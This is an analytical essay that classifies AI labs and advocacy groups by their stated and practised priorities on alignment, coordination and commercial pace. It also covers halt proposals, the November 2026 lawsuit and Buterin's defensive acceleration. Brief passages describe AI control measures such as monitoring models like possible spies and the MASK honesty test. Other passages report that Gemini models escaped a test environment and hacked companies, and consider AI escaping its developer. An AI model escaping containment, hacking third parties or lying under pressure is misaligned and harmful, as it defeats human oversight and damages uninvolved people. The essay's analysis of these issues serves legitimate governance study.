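On September 12, Hassabis endorsed the direction of Amodei's pacing essay and linked it to his own proposal, according to NDTV's *"Governments Should Listen": Rishi Sunak Backs Calls To Slow Advanced AI Race* (2026). In late November, he also supported British prime minister Andy Burnham's initiative to have the G20 countries agree on a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027.

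10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four guardrails. People must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage the risks. AI must serve the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors. Zaobao's *英首相拟推动全球AI监管机制 Anthropic表示支持* reports that Burnham had questioned Hassabis and Amodei on November 28 about the dangers, and that their answers helped harden his position.

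Hassabis reposted Burnham's statement and wrote that human oversight and adaptable safety standards were essential, as 凤凰网's *伯纳姆警告AI或逼近自我进化临界点，划红线称人类必须掌控AI* (2026) reported. His support is weak evidence of what he puts first, because the guardrails include some alignment, some outside checking and some protection against misuse, and none of them limits how capable a model may become. Few people know what form the pact will take, and the US government resists international regulation, according to a Politico report cited in enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*.

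### Google DeepMind's safety plan and its release schedule

Google DeepMind's technical plan is more detailed than its politics. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which Rohin Shah and colleagues published in April 2025, concentrates on misuse and misalignment. The plan against misuse is to test for dangerous abilities, protect the model's weights and restrict who can use those abilities.

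The plan has two lines of defense against misalignment. The first is to train the model well, which becomes difficult when people can no longer judge its work unaided. The researchers therefore want AI to help with the judging, for example by having two copies of a model debate so that a person can spot the flaws in each side's argument. The second is to assume that the training may have failed and treat the model like an employee who might be a spy, with limited access and constant monitoring. This is a serious alignment plan, but it is a research agenda and doesn't commit Google to stop if the research is late.

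Google DeepMind first published its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024. The framework defines critical capability levels, such as being able to give a novice substantial help with a biological weapon, and pairs them with security measures and limits on deployment. A version from September 2025 added levels for harmful manipulation and extended the rules on models that might resist human control. But in the February 2025 version, Google wrote that its own adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. That condition makes it hard to use the framework as evidence that Google would hold back alone. Hassabis made a similar point in February 2026, when the BBC asked whether he could slow things down and he said his firm was only one player in the ecosystem, according to Antena 3's *Șeful diviziei AI de la Google*.

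Hassabis also no longer runs the lab. In August he became its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, and Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations, reporting to Google's chief executive, according to Engadget's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping down* (2026). When a chairman and an operating head seem to want different things, the operating head's views better predict what the company will do next.

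Kavukcuoglu's priorities sound different from Hassabis's. In an interview reported on September 25, less than two weeks after Hassabis endorsed pacing, Kavukcuoglu said Google wanted to release Gemini 4 "as soon as possible" and continue with "fast-paced iterations", according to BolNews' *Google Accelerates Gemini 4 Launch; Closes AI Gap*. Google hadn't released a flagship model since November 2025. It had promised Gemini 3.5 Pro for June but dropped it to concentrate on smaller models. Dropping it must have been expensive, but Google didn't give safety as the reason, so the decision doesn't count as a sacrifice for safety.

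Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on September 30 in Kavukcuoglu's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). At first, Google offered it only to members of its Fairwind Program, which is meant for governments and trusted partners who need the company's strongest cybersecurity models, according to Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'*. On October 13, Google opened it to developers, businesses and consumers, as Kavukcuoglu announced in a second post. Google released the next model, Gemini 4 Carbon, to a small group of cyber defenders on October 28 and to the public on November 10, according to Newsbricks' *Google Launches Gemini 4Carbon With Advanced AI Capabilities* (2026).

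Both restricted periods lasted 13 days. They gave defenders a head start and Google some time to strengthen its safeguards, so they are modest evidence that Google cares about defense. They were also less than half as long as the review Hassabis had proposed for the whole industry, though Google may have done more testing before each announcement.

Google's *The latest AI news we announced in November 2026* (2026) lists two more models, Neon and Hydrogen. That makes four models in seven weeks, counting Argon's general release, though three is a fairer count of frontier models because Hydrogen is built for speed in everyday work. This schedule doesn't contradict Hassabis's endorsement, since Amodei's version of pacing allows new releases, but it does make it hard to find anything the endorsement changed.

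In August, Google invested an undisclosed sum in Discovery Loop, a startup that aims to build AI models that improve themselves with little or no human help. Jeff Dean, the outgoing chief scientist, left to found it. The investment is harder to reconcile with Hassabis's views, because three weeks earlier he had written in his essay that controlling self-improving systems was a coming problem.

In September, The Wall Street Journal reported that Gemini models had escaped their test environment and hacked three companies. According to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon explained*, Google now monitors Argon's reasoning and actions and can stop a task that goes beyond what the user intended. Unlike OpenAI, which paused training after an incident of its own, Google isn't known to have done so.

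Alex Turner, one of the researchers behind the technical safety plan, resigned in the summer. Mowshowitz reports that Turner said he had tried and failed to stop Google from letting the Department of War use its models for almost anything, including autonomous weapons. Like Anthropic's refusal of similar terms, the episode is mainly evidence about limits on military work, but it also shows that Google can overrule its safety researchers.

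Hassabis wants coordination but hasn't made it a condition for building AI, so coordination isn't Google DeepMind's stated first priority. In practice, the lab seems to put commercial goals first, since it sped up when it was behind and Google invested in self-improving AI. Confidence is low because nobody outside the lab knows whether its safety staff asked for more time and were refused.

### Meta: alignment as a selling point

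Mark Zuckerberg has said more clearly than Hassabis what a lab should do when alignment falls behind. On September 15 he wrote that every lab has the responsibility and incentive to move at the pace safe training requires, and doesn't need an industry-wide agreement to do it. Mathur (2026) quotes him in *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* as saying that Meta delayed its Muse model "for several months to focus on safety and security" without asking competitors to wait.

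Judged only by length, this delay is a larger sacrifice than Anthropic's six weeks. A company that slows itself down until its model is safe is alignment-first by the test for stated priorities, but Zuckerberg gives commercial reasons for doing so. He expects trust and alignment to set AI products apart, because nobody wants an agent that ignores instructions, and he points out that companies are liable for the harm their systems do. On this view, a commercially minded company would delay the same model for as many months as an alignment-first one.

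They would behave differently when customers couldn't see the problem or didn't mind it. An agent that breaks into a stranger's network may be doing what its user wants. A model that behaves well under every test but would misbehave only when it was much more powerful would still sell well in the meantime. Liability covers some of these cases but weakens as the damage grows, since a company worth $1 trillion that caused $10 trillion of harm could pay for at most a tenth of it.

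Zuckerberg disclosed the delay afterwards, in a post arguing against a coordinated slowdown, and gave its length only as "several months". Nobody outside Meta can tell how much of that time the model would have needed anyway.

He also said that Meta had committed to using most of its computing power to serve people rather than to race toward recursive self-improvement. But Meta runs apps for billions of people, so the promise fits its business. The promise also limits only the share of computing power that Meta uses for self-improvement, so the amount can grow as Meta's total grows.

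Meta set up its own super PAC partly to oppose state AI rules, which suggests that it does not put coordination first. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, co-wrote a national-security strategy for superintelligence, but that was before he joined the company.

Meta's stated priority is therefore alignment, for commercial reasons. We have moderate confidence that its conduct fits a commercial priority. Evidence that Meta had held back a model that customers wanted and lawyers had cleared would change this assessment.

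### Is releasing open weights a form of defense?

Meta has released many open-weight models, starting with the Llama series in 2023, and this is arguably a defense strategy. In a 2024 letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, Zuckerberg argued that outsiders can inspect an open model for faults and that institutions with a lot of computing power can use it to keep smaller attackers in check. If a criminal can run ten copies of a model to look for holes in a hospital's software, a security company can run a thousand copies of it to find them first. Mathur reports that in his August 2026 essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg added the political argument that no small group of companies or governments should hold most of the power of advanced AI.

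Critics reply that finding a security hole doesn't fix it. A hospital may take months to install a patch, and a criminal needs only one unpatched hole. Anyone who downloads the weights can also train the safeguards away, and Meta can't recall a model that proves more dangerous than expected. The argument from computing power is weakest in biology, where a thousand copies of a model might design a vaccine quickly but couldn't manufacture and distribute it.

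Google's Fairwind Program gives defenders access to a model without releasing it to attackers at the same time. But Google decides who counts as a defender, and a hospital in a poor country may not be included. Zuckerberg's worry about concentrated power applies here, so the disagreement depends partly on whether people fear attackers or gatekeepers more. It also depends on the model. Releasing one well behind the frontier is much safer, because defenders have already had time to use a stronger one.

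Someone who put defense first would presumably time each release to suit defenders and help them use it. Meta has simpler reasons to release weights. In the 2024 letter, Zuckerberg explained that Meta's business isn't selling access to models and that he doesn't want to depend on a competitor's closed platform. Open release therefore costs Meta less revenue than it would cost OpenAI or Anthropic, so it is weak evidence that Meta puts defense first.

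### Microsoft: a philosophy without a test

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, describes his aim as "humanist superintelligence". In his November 2025 essay *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, he wrote that Microsoft would build very capable systems for particular problems, such as medical diagnosis and clean energy, and keep them within limits and under human control. He doubted that anyone knows how to contain, let alone align, a system designed to keep getting smarter than people. A month later he told Bloomberg that Microsoft would stop developing any system that might escape human control.

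Suleyman had called for regulation earlier, in *The Coming Wave*, a 2023 book written with Michael Bhaskar. He argued that only certified developers should build the most advanced AI systems, and that governments should use bottlenecks such as the supply of chips to gain time. He also wanted audits and international treaties. This position is close to coordination-first, but he took it before he joined Microsoft in 2024, and it doesn't bind the company.

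Microsoft's formal policy, the Frontier Governance Framework of February 2025, is more useful. In it, the company said it would pause development and deployment if it found a risk it couldn't sufficiently reduce. Based on this policy and Suleyman's promise, Microsoft's stated priority is alignment-first. Confidence in this classification is low because neither document gives outsiders a test for when Microsoft should stop.

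Microsoft's conduct is best classified as "no identifiable priority" because there is almost no relevant evidence. The company isn't known to have held back a finished model or paused a training run for safety. Its slower progress at the frontier may not reflect caution, since it was free to rely on OpenAI's models while its own were catching up. Publishing a perplexity score for one of its models in November was helpful to anyone who wants common limits, but it required little sacrifice. There is also no known case in which Microsoft chose sales over safety.

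### xAI: "Dario is right"

An hour after Amodei published his pacing essay, Elon Musk quoted it on X and wrote "Dario is right". Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, called this a surprise because Musk had pointedly stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown. But in March 2023 Musk signed the open letter that asked labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. He incorporated xAI, now called SpaceXAI, the same month.

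Rubio-Licht reports that a few days after endorsing Amodei, Musk proposed that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and three or four leading Chinese companies let rivals test their models before release. Rivals would look hard for faults, but they might also exaggerate them or copy what they learned. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can't change a company's behavior by themselves. Someone also has to require the company to fix the faults they find. Musk's proposal doesn't include that requirement, and it wouldn't slow any company down unless a failed test delayed a release.

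xAI's published safety policy is unusual in giving numbers. Its Risk Management Framework of August 2025 uses a test called MASK to judge the danger of losing control of a model. The testers first ask neutral questions to find out what the model believes. Then they put it under pressure to say something else, for example by telling it to promote a product with a known defect, and count how often it contradicts its own belief. xAI's condition for deployment was that the model lie less than half the time, so a model that lied in 49 of 100 cases would pass. A measurable limit is better than a vague one, but this one is very lenient, and a model could be honest in such conversations and still escape from a test environment.

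xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report and published one only in August. By the end of September 2026, Grok 4.7 was tied for first with Argon and GPT-6 Astra on a cybersecurity benchmark, according to Engadget. The company therefore can't excuse a weak policy by saying its models are far behind.

David Sacks, a former Trump official, responded to the September essays by daring OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Musk could have accepted the same challenge for xAI, but no delay, pause or transfer of staff is known to have followed his post. The post was three words of agreement, which is too little to count as a stated priority. The entry for conduct is "commercial", with low confidence, because the late Grok 4 report is only a small case of choosing speed over safety and Musk might want a leading AI company for reasons that have little to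 do with profit.

### The four labs compared

| As of November 30, 2026 | Stated priority | Costliest known act for safety | Conduct and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | None of the three; wants coordination but doesn't make it a condition | Restricted launches of Argon and Carbon, 13 days each | Commercial priority, low |
| Meta | Alignment, for commercial and legal reasons | Muse delayed by several months | Commercial priority, moderate |
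| Microsoft | Alignment-first, low confidence | None known | No identifiable priority, moderate |
| xAI | Not stated | None known | Commercial priority, low |

For Microsoft, moderate confidence means that the public evidence is probably too thin to support any label. The company's internal records might settle the question quickly. The labels for Google and xAI could also change quickly. If Google held back its next flagship model for the full 30 days that Hassabis proposed, while OpenAI and Anthropic kept releasing models, that would be Google's first clear sacrifice for safety.

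## Groups that want development halted

Every lab discussed so far intends to keep building more capable AI, including those that have asked for common limits. Several nonprofits and protest groups want all of them to stop. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has published a detailed case for a halt. Unusually for a campaigning group, it spent two decades working on alignment first.

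### The case for an off switch

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) forecasts that AI smarter than the smartest people could arrive in the 2020s or 2030s, while learning to control its goals could take decades. If both forecasts are right, alignment research will come too late unless somebody holds AI development back. Barnett and Scher belong to MIRI's technical governance team and write for the team rather than MIRI as a whole.

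Barnett and Scher want governments first to build an "off switch", the technical, legal and institutional ability to stop dangerous AI work anywhere in the world. Governments would later use it to impose a halt until researchers have good reason to believe that they can continue without a catastrophe. For now, Barnett and Scher ask only for the switch, because too few people in power want a halt. Someone who thinks a halt is unnecessary might still support the switch as a precaution.

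They compare this plan with three other ways the world might go.

In a US national project, the government takes charge of AI development, builds superintelligence before China does and uses it to stop every rival. Barnett and Scher list seven difficulties, including keeping the lead, preventing theft, avoiding war, controlling the AI and making sure nobody inside the project seizes power. They don't give probabilities, but if the project had an independent 80% chance of overcoming each, its chance of overcoming all seven would be 0.8^7, or about 21%. A halt also needs several difficult things to go right, so the same arithmetic counts against it.

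The light-touch future resembles the present, with companies competing under little regulation. Barnett and Scher don't think it can last, because they expect governments to step in once private companies can design new weapons. Until then, they expect foreign states to steal the best models and developers to release dangerous ones openly. They doubt that better defenses would offset these risks, because biological weapons seem much easier to build than to defend against.

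In the last scenario, states slow each other down by threatening to sabotage AI projects. This works only if each state can see what the others are building and disrupt it before they gain a decisive lead. The projects' security would have to keep out terrorists but not foreign spies. Barnett and Scher suspect that states would need to monitor each other so closely that the arrangement would resemble an off switch.

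Their paper rates how much of each major danger the four futures involve:

| | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Permanent bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are judgments, and those in the top row seem to assume that the halt works. The paper lists "difficult to implement" as a drawback of the halt but doesn't raise any of its ratings to reflect this. If a halt collapsed after five years because one country had been cheating, everyone else would rush to catch up, which could be very dangerous. The paper does count possible failure against the national project, which it rates high for loss of control because the developers might fail to align their AI. A fair comparison would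 count the ways each plan could fail.

### Chips, inspectors and research

A halt would depend mainly on control of computing power. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of advanced chips, which only a few companies can make. The chips are easy to count and hard to hide in large numbers, so governments could record where they are and monitor how they are used. If something looked suspicious, inspectors could visit the data center or check its logs.

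Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, proposes a treaty under which an international body would monitor AI development and enforce a ban on large training runs. The treaty would also restrict some research to slow the improvement of algorithms, which could otherwise quickly make a limit on chips useless. If training a dangerous model took 100,000 chips today and better algorithms cut that number by two-thirds every year, about 400 chips would be enough after five years, and two after ten. These figures are only an illustration, but MIRI's draft agreement, by Scher and colleagues, is meant to be able to last for decades, and no inspectorate could watch every pair of chips in the world for that long.

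Restrictions on research are much harder to enforce than restrictions on chips, because a researcher needs only a notebook to write down a good idea. Barnett and Scher also mention that countries could keep chips in secret military facilities or learn to manufacture their own. Much of their paper is a list of about 400 open questions, including how an off switch would be designed in detail.

These groups expect a halt to come in up to three stages. Governments might first have to deal with an emergency, such as an AI system that has escaped from its developer. They would then pause development for months or years while they set up the inspections needed for a longer moratorium. The United States could begin the pause alone if American companies were far enough ahead, and use the time to negotiate. Pausing alone would also be a sacrifice, which would give other countries a reason to believe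 that the Americans were worried. If the lead were small, China would have to pause at the same time.

The paper's main precedents are the Biological Weapons Convention and the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The convention is a discouraging example because the Soviet Union signed it and then ran a large secret weapons program. Barnett and Scher concede that neither treaty is a close match, since countries gave up much less by accepting those bans than they would by giving up more powerful AI.

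### What would end the halt?

The groups would probably agree about what governments should do next year. Their differences would become obvious if somebody solved alignment.

MIRI wants to delay superintelligence "for as long as necessary". Barnett and Scher would keep the halt until researchers had robust solutions to the technical problems, and then allow cautious development, perhaps in a single international project like the physics laboratory CERN. Some AI work could continue during the halt. MIRI's president, Nate Soares, has called on governments to halt the training of general-purpose systems and suggested that researchers work on specialized ones, such as those for cancer research or safer self-driving cars, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings*.

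The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement called for a ban on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and strong public support for doing so (You On AI Field Guide, *Statement on Superintelligence*). PauseAI, a protest movement that began in the Netherlands in 2023, wants a temporary pause on training the most powerful general systems until developers know how to make them safe and can keep them under democratic control.

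ControlAI, a campaign group, lobbies lawmakers. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, ControlAI's founder, Miotti (2026), urged governments to ban superintelligence immediately instead of waiting for another warning. In 2024, he and several co-authors proposed preventing it for 20 years while countries built institutions to oversee AI. StopAI, a small group in San Francisco, wants a permanent ban. The positions of PauseAI and StopAI described here date from 2023 to 2025 and may have changed.

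If researchers found a way to align a superintelligence and nearly every expert agreed that it worked, MIRI would presumably let a careful project begin. The Future of Life Institute would ask whether the public wanted one, while StopAI would keep the ban.

All five groups are coordination-first by the definition of "first" used here, because each treats a binding limit as a condition for further development. But MIRI wants the limit in order to gain time for alignment. In terms of theories of victory, its plan is a halt, and its end state includes AI that people can safely build. StopAI's end state is the ban itself, and progress on alignment could hurt its cause by making superintelligence look acceptable. The Future of Life Institute and PauseAI consider alignment necessary but not sufficient. A useful classification therefore needs a second entry after "coordination-first" for what each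 group wants coordination to achieve.

This second entry also places MIRI closer to Anthropic than their public arguments suggest. Both believe that superintelligence must not be built until developers know how to align it. Anthropic thinks developers can learn this by building more capable models carefully, and is willing to continue without a binding agreement. MIRI thinks continuing is likely to kill everyone before developers learn enough.

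They also share a weakness, since Anthropic hasn't said what test result would make it stop and MIRI hasn't said what result would make it agree to resume. Barnett and Scher admit that researchers don't yet know what all the technical problems are, let alone how to solve them. If nobody can say what would count as a solution, a temporary halt may become permanent.

### MIRI's move from research to advocacy

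From 2000 to about 2022, MIRI mostly did technical research on how to build smarter-than-human AI without a catastrophe. It began to move toward policy and communications in mid-2023 and announced the change early in 2024. MIRI now gives policy, communications and technical governance research priority over alignment research. Through its communications, MIRI aims to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier development worldwide, which goes further than the off switch that Barnett and Scher ask for.

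The main reason was a forecast by MIRI's research scientists. MIRI reported that they expected an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone developed smarter-than-human AI this decade, and that they couldn't rule out somebody doing so within a year or two. More alignment research would be little help if its results were likely to come decades too late. MIRI also saw a new opportunity, because policymakers had begun to take the risk of extinction seriously.

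MIRI's move from alignment-first to coordination-first is the clearest change of category among the actors classified here. It moved because it changed its mind about how quickly alignment research could succeed and whether governments might listen. Its goal is still for humanity to survive the arrival of superintelligence.

The change is also good evidence of MIRI's priorities, because an organization that still put alignment first would be unlikely to cut back the research it was best known for. MIRI may also have lost some donors because of the change. In December 2025, it held its first fundraiser in six years, with a target of $6 million, and wrote that it didn't know how many past funders would support its new work (MIRI, 2025). It received about $1.8 million in donations and $1.6 million in matching funds, a little over half its target. The shortfall could have other explanations,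 such as a lack of practice at fundraising.

Soares's personal finances support the view that he believes in the danger from AI, but they don't help show which strategy he prefers. He told an interviewer in October 2026 that he doesn't save for retirement because he puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 50%, a choice that will cost him if he is wrong. He also said that he hadn't paid into his retirement account for ten years, so he was already not saving when MIRI worked mainly on alignment.

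### An international aim and a domestic audience

MIRI expected to spend about $8 million in 2026. Its median projection was $3.2 million for outreach, $2.3 million for research and $2.6 million for operations, which puts outreach about 40% above research. The research figure includes most of the governance team's work and, presumably, the small amount of alignment research that MIRI still does. The whole budget is about a fifth of what Anthropic gave to one side's fundraising group in the midterm elections.

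Much of the outreach in 2025 concerned *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a bestseller by Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a MIRI founder. According to MIRI, producing and promoting the book cost far more than it earned. The communications team had about seven full-time employees, including Soares and Yudkowsky. The governance team helped draft a treaty and an international agreement, but its meetings and briefings mostly involved the US federal government. Scher also spoke to a United Nations scientific board about verification, MIRI's chief executive testified to a Canadian parliamentary committee, and the team took part in drafting a European code of practice.

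The other groups also spend much of their effort on public opinion and national politics. The Future of Life Institute's projects in 2026 include its report card on AI companies, a public assembly and a campaign called Protect What's Human. The institute also makes grants. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, a September statement on the institute's behalf, Aguirre (2026) welcomed calls for pacing but said the situation required practical solutions. By the end of 2025, ControlAI had won the support of more than 100 British parliamentarians for binding rules on the most powerful AI. PauseAI organizes demonstrations, and members of StopAI have accepted arrest for blocking the entrance to OpenAI's offices.

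In March 2026, the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and PauseAI endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which calls for keeping people in charge of AI. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the American Federation of Teachers and several religious organizations also endorsed it. A coalition this broad can put a lot of pressure on politicians, but many of its members probably care more about jobs or children than about superintelligence. The same is true of Team Human, a campaign that more than 60 popular online creators launched in October. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, the campaign asks for an international agreement to slow AI down, which is less than a halt.

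The halt groups write about an international agreement but direct most of their known effort at persuading the public and politicians at home, particularly in the United States and Britain. The two can be consistent, since no president will negotiate a treaty that voters and Congress don't want, and Barnett and Scher call support from key decision-makers the most difficult hurdle. But a halt would need China's consent just as much, and very little of this work seems aimed at anyone in Beijing.

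### The November lawsuit

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to freeze frontier development at Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business (formerly xAI). The plaintiffs in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) are the fund itself, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI. None of the five halt groups is a plaintiff. One of the plaintiffs' lawyers works for Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which endorsed the March declaration.

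The suit relies on a California law against unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices that the plaintiffs consider unlawful:

- having AI systems improve themselves recursively
- building AI that matches or surpasses people at most mental tasks
- deploying advanced models that could cause a catastrophe
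- deploying models that break into other people's computers
- deploying models that their developers may be unable to contain

Much of the plaintiffs' evidence comes from the companies. The plaintiffs cite Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI goes "really, really badly", and Anthropic's warning in its stock-market filing that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. After summarizing the companies' warnings, they add that "Defendants are not wrong". The strategy is clever, but if it works, company lawyers may advise executives to say less about the risks.

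The plaintiffs want an immediate ban on developing or deploying any system more capable than the company's best current model, according to *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026). Legal Reader's *Internet Safety Groups, Consumer Advocates Sue AI Industry Over New Risks* reports that the order would also forbid work on AI that keeps improving itself without human oversight. If the court took the first part literally, each company would have its own limit, and Meta couldn't legally catch up with OpenAI. Somebody would also have to decide how to compare models, a problem OpenAI hoped perplexity would help with.

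Phil Aroneanu, who runs Irreplaceable Education Fund, wants the freeze to last until the technology is under control and Americans have "a say and a stake in its future", as quoted in Common Dreams' *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech’s Advanced, Unregulated, and ‘Insane’ AI*. His two conditions resemble the Future of Life Institute's. The head of Heat Initiative emphasized harm to children, so the plaintiffs may not all agree on when to lift the freeze.

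Eight states have asked courts for narrower orders, which would bar OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. These orders would make further development conditional on alignment, whereas the nonprofits' suit asks for a general limit on capability. A third kind of lawsuit instead accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of breaking competition law by agreeing to slow down.

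An agreement between companies could count as a conspiracy. A court order would avoid that risk, but it would bind only the five defendants. The nonprofits filed their request on November 12, and no court had ruled on it by the next day.

### Would a halt just help China?

A freeze on American companies alone would face the most common objection, that it hands the lead to rivals. The Trump administration has declined to regulate AI on a large scale partly because it fears losing ground to China.

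MIRI's main answer to concerns about rivals is that the halt should be global. Every country would follow the same rules and be inspected, so no government would have to take another's restraint on trust. MIRI also believes that no country can win the race, because a superintelligence built with current methods would kill people everywhere. If that is right, finishing second is no worse than finishing first. But how much people worry about rivals depends largely on how hard they think alignment is. Someone who thinks it is fairly easy expects the winner to gain enormous power and thinks the loser might live under its rule. MIRI's answer won't convince that person, who sees even a small chance that China cheats as a serious problem.

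In October 2026, MIRI updated a memo that collects statements about cooperating on AI made since 2017 by the Chinese government and prominent figures. The memo is a useful reply to people who say China would never negotiate. But by the standard applied to companies earlier, the statements are weak evidence that China would cooperate, because they don't commit anyone to act. Letting foreign inspectors into a Chinese data center would be much stronger evidence.

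Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who advise the US government on AI risk, raise a more practical objection. In *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, an interview with Shapira, Jeremie Harris called a treaty "a non-starter" because ratifying it would take a two-thirds majority in the Senate. He expects Trump and Xi to make a deal only after a rogue AI has killed many people. Even then, he said, the United States would lack the technology to check that China had stopped.

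His objection is stronger against a treaty signed soon than against the off switch. Barnett and Scher also think a disaster might trigger a halt, so they want governments to develop the means of verification beforehand. The Harris brothers want enforcement tools ready too. They disagree with MIRI about whether an agreement is possible without a catastrophe, but both recommend much of the same preparation.

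Another danger is that a government might capture the authority enforcing a halt, which would be extremely powerful because it could shut down AI projects anywhere in the world. Barnett and Scher hope that shared control and equal rules would prevent this, though they still rate the danger of a permanent bad regime as medium. They argue that the national project would be worse because a single country would have that power from the beginning.

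None of these replies shows that a halt is enforceable today, but they are decent reasons to study how to enforce one, which would cost far less than imposing it. The most useful next step would be a trial of chip monitoring by countries that don't trust each other.

### Verdicts as of November 30, 2026

| | What would end the halt | Classification | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Robust solutions to alignment | Coordination-first, to gain time for alignment | High |
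| Future of Life Institute | Scientific consensus on safety and strong public support | Coordination-first, for alignment and public consent | Moderate |
| PauseAI | Safe systems under democratic control | Coordination-first, for alignment and public consent | Low |
| ControlAI | Unclear; its founder's 2024 plan proposed 20 years | Coordination-first, to build oversight | Low |
| StopAI | Nothing | Coordination-first, with the ban as the end state | Moderate |

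MIRI's classification is high-confidence because it gave up most of its alignment research and spent money it didn't recover on a book calling for a halt. These are different kinds of sacrifice, and nothing it has done suggests another priority. The Future of Life Institute's conditions are clear, but its published projects don't show how it divides its money. StopAI's members have risked prison, which is a large sacrifice, but blocking OpenAI's door is equally consistent with wanting a temporary pause.

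The labels for PauseAI and ControlAI are based mostly on what the groups ask for. Financial accounts showing how much each group spends on treaty work, public campaigns and technical research would make the labels more certain.

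## Writers and funders who put defense first

Governments would have to agree on a halt and enforce it. Some writers and funders doubt they will, or don't want anyone to have that much power, so they would rather make society harder to attack. The best known is Vitalik Buterin, whose term "defensive acceleration" is often shortened to d/acc.

### What Buterin wants to accelerate

In 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen published a manifesto praising faster technology. According to Fortune (2023), Buterin answered with a 10,000-word essay, *My techno-optimism* (2023). In it he agrees that technology has done enormous good and that delaying it does harm. But he thinks its direction matters as well as its speed, and that the profit motive alone won't steer it the right way. For example, the ozone layer is recovering because countries agreed to protect it.

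He divides the defensive technologies he wants to speed up into four kinds, two physical and two digital. He separates the digital ones by how easily reasonable people can agree on who the attacker is. Everyone can agree that someone who empties a stranger's account is a thief, but people often disagree about who is spreading falsehoods.

| Kind of defense | Some of Buterin's examples |
|---|---|
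| Large-scale physical | Satellite internet; tools for living without long supply chains |
| Biological | Air filters, cheap tests, vaccines that can be made locally |
| Cyber | Secure chips in phones, hardened operating systems, cryptography |
| Information | Prediction markets; Community Notes, which shows corrections that users across the political spectrum approve |

The sorting is rough, and Buterin admits that some technologies help both sides or change sides over time.

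His reasons are political as well as practical. He thinks Switzerland can give its cantons so much power partly because its mountains make it hard to invade. In the same way, a country with secure computers has less reason to spy on its citizens to catch hackers, and one that can make vaccines quickly has less reason to punish people for spreading a disease.

This explains why Buterin distrusts both unrestrained acceleration and central control. He sympathizes with accelerationists who say that regulators approve medicines too slowly. But he thinks that when they champion military technology, they assume the strongest country will always be on the right side. He is equally wary of plans to save the world by giving a small group extreme and secret powers. In nine small online polls, he asked whether people would rather let one organization monopolize advanced AI for a decade or delay it by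 a decade for everyone. The majority preferred the delay every time, whether the monopolist was a company, a government or an international body, though the people who answer his polls are not a random sample.

Having many competing AIs doesn't reassure Buterin much. Ethereum's developers tried to prevent any one program from running most of the network, and the largest program's share fell from above 70% to under 45%, but only because people worked at it. They might not have time to do the same with AI. In an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Buterin explained that steady exponential growth preserves the ratio between competitors. If two AIs both double in ability every six months and one starts 20% ahead, it stays 20% ahead. But if being ahead also makes an AI improve faster, its lead keeps growing until nobody can check it.

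Buterin concedes in his 2023 essay that none of the four kinds of defense solves the problem of superintelligence. He tentatively proposes building tools that people work with closely, then connecting brains to computers, and eventually merging people with AI.

### Liability and a pause button

AI safety researchers objected that there might not be time for this approach. If human-level AI is three years away and superintelligence another three, they argued, speeding up good technology isn't enough, and someone also has to slow down dangerous technology. Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, called this the most compelling argument against his first essay and discussed two ways to slow AI down.

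He would start with liability, so that people who cause harm with AI can be sued. He would put much of it on users, since they decide what the AI does. But many users couldn't pay for a catastrophe, so he would also make the companies that develop or deploy a model liable. His most unusual idea is to extend liability to the owners of equipment that an AI takes over during a catastrophic attack, which would give a laboratory, for example, a strong reason to secure its machines.

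Liability is weakest against the worst disasters. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil points out in AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024) that nobody can sue after human extinction, or after a disaster that stops the courts from working. Buterin's extension has a related problem. A small hospital would go bankrupt long before it had paid for a catastrophe, so it has no more reason to prevent $10 billion of damage than $100 million.

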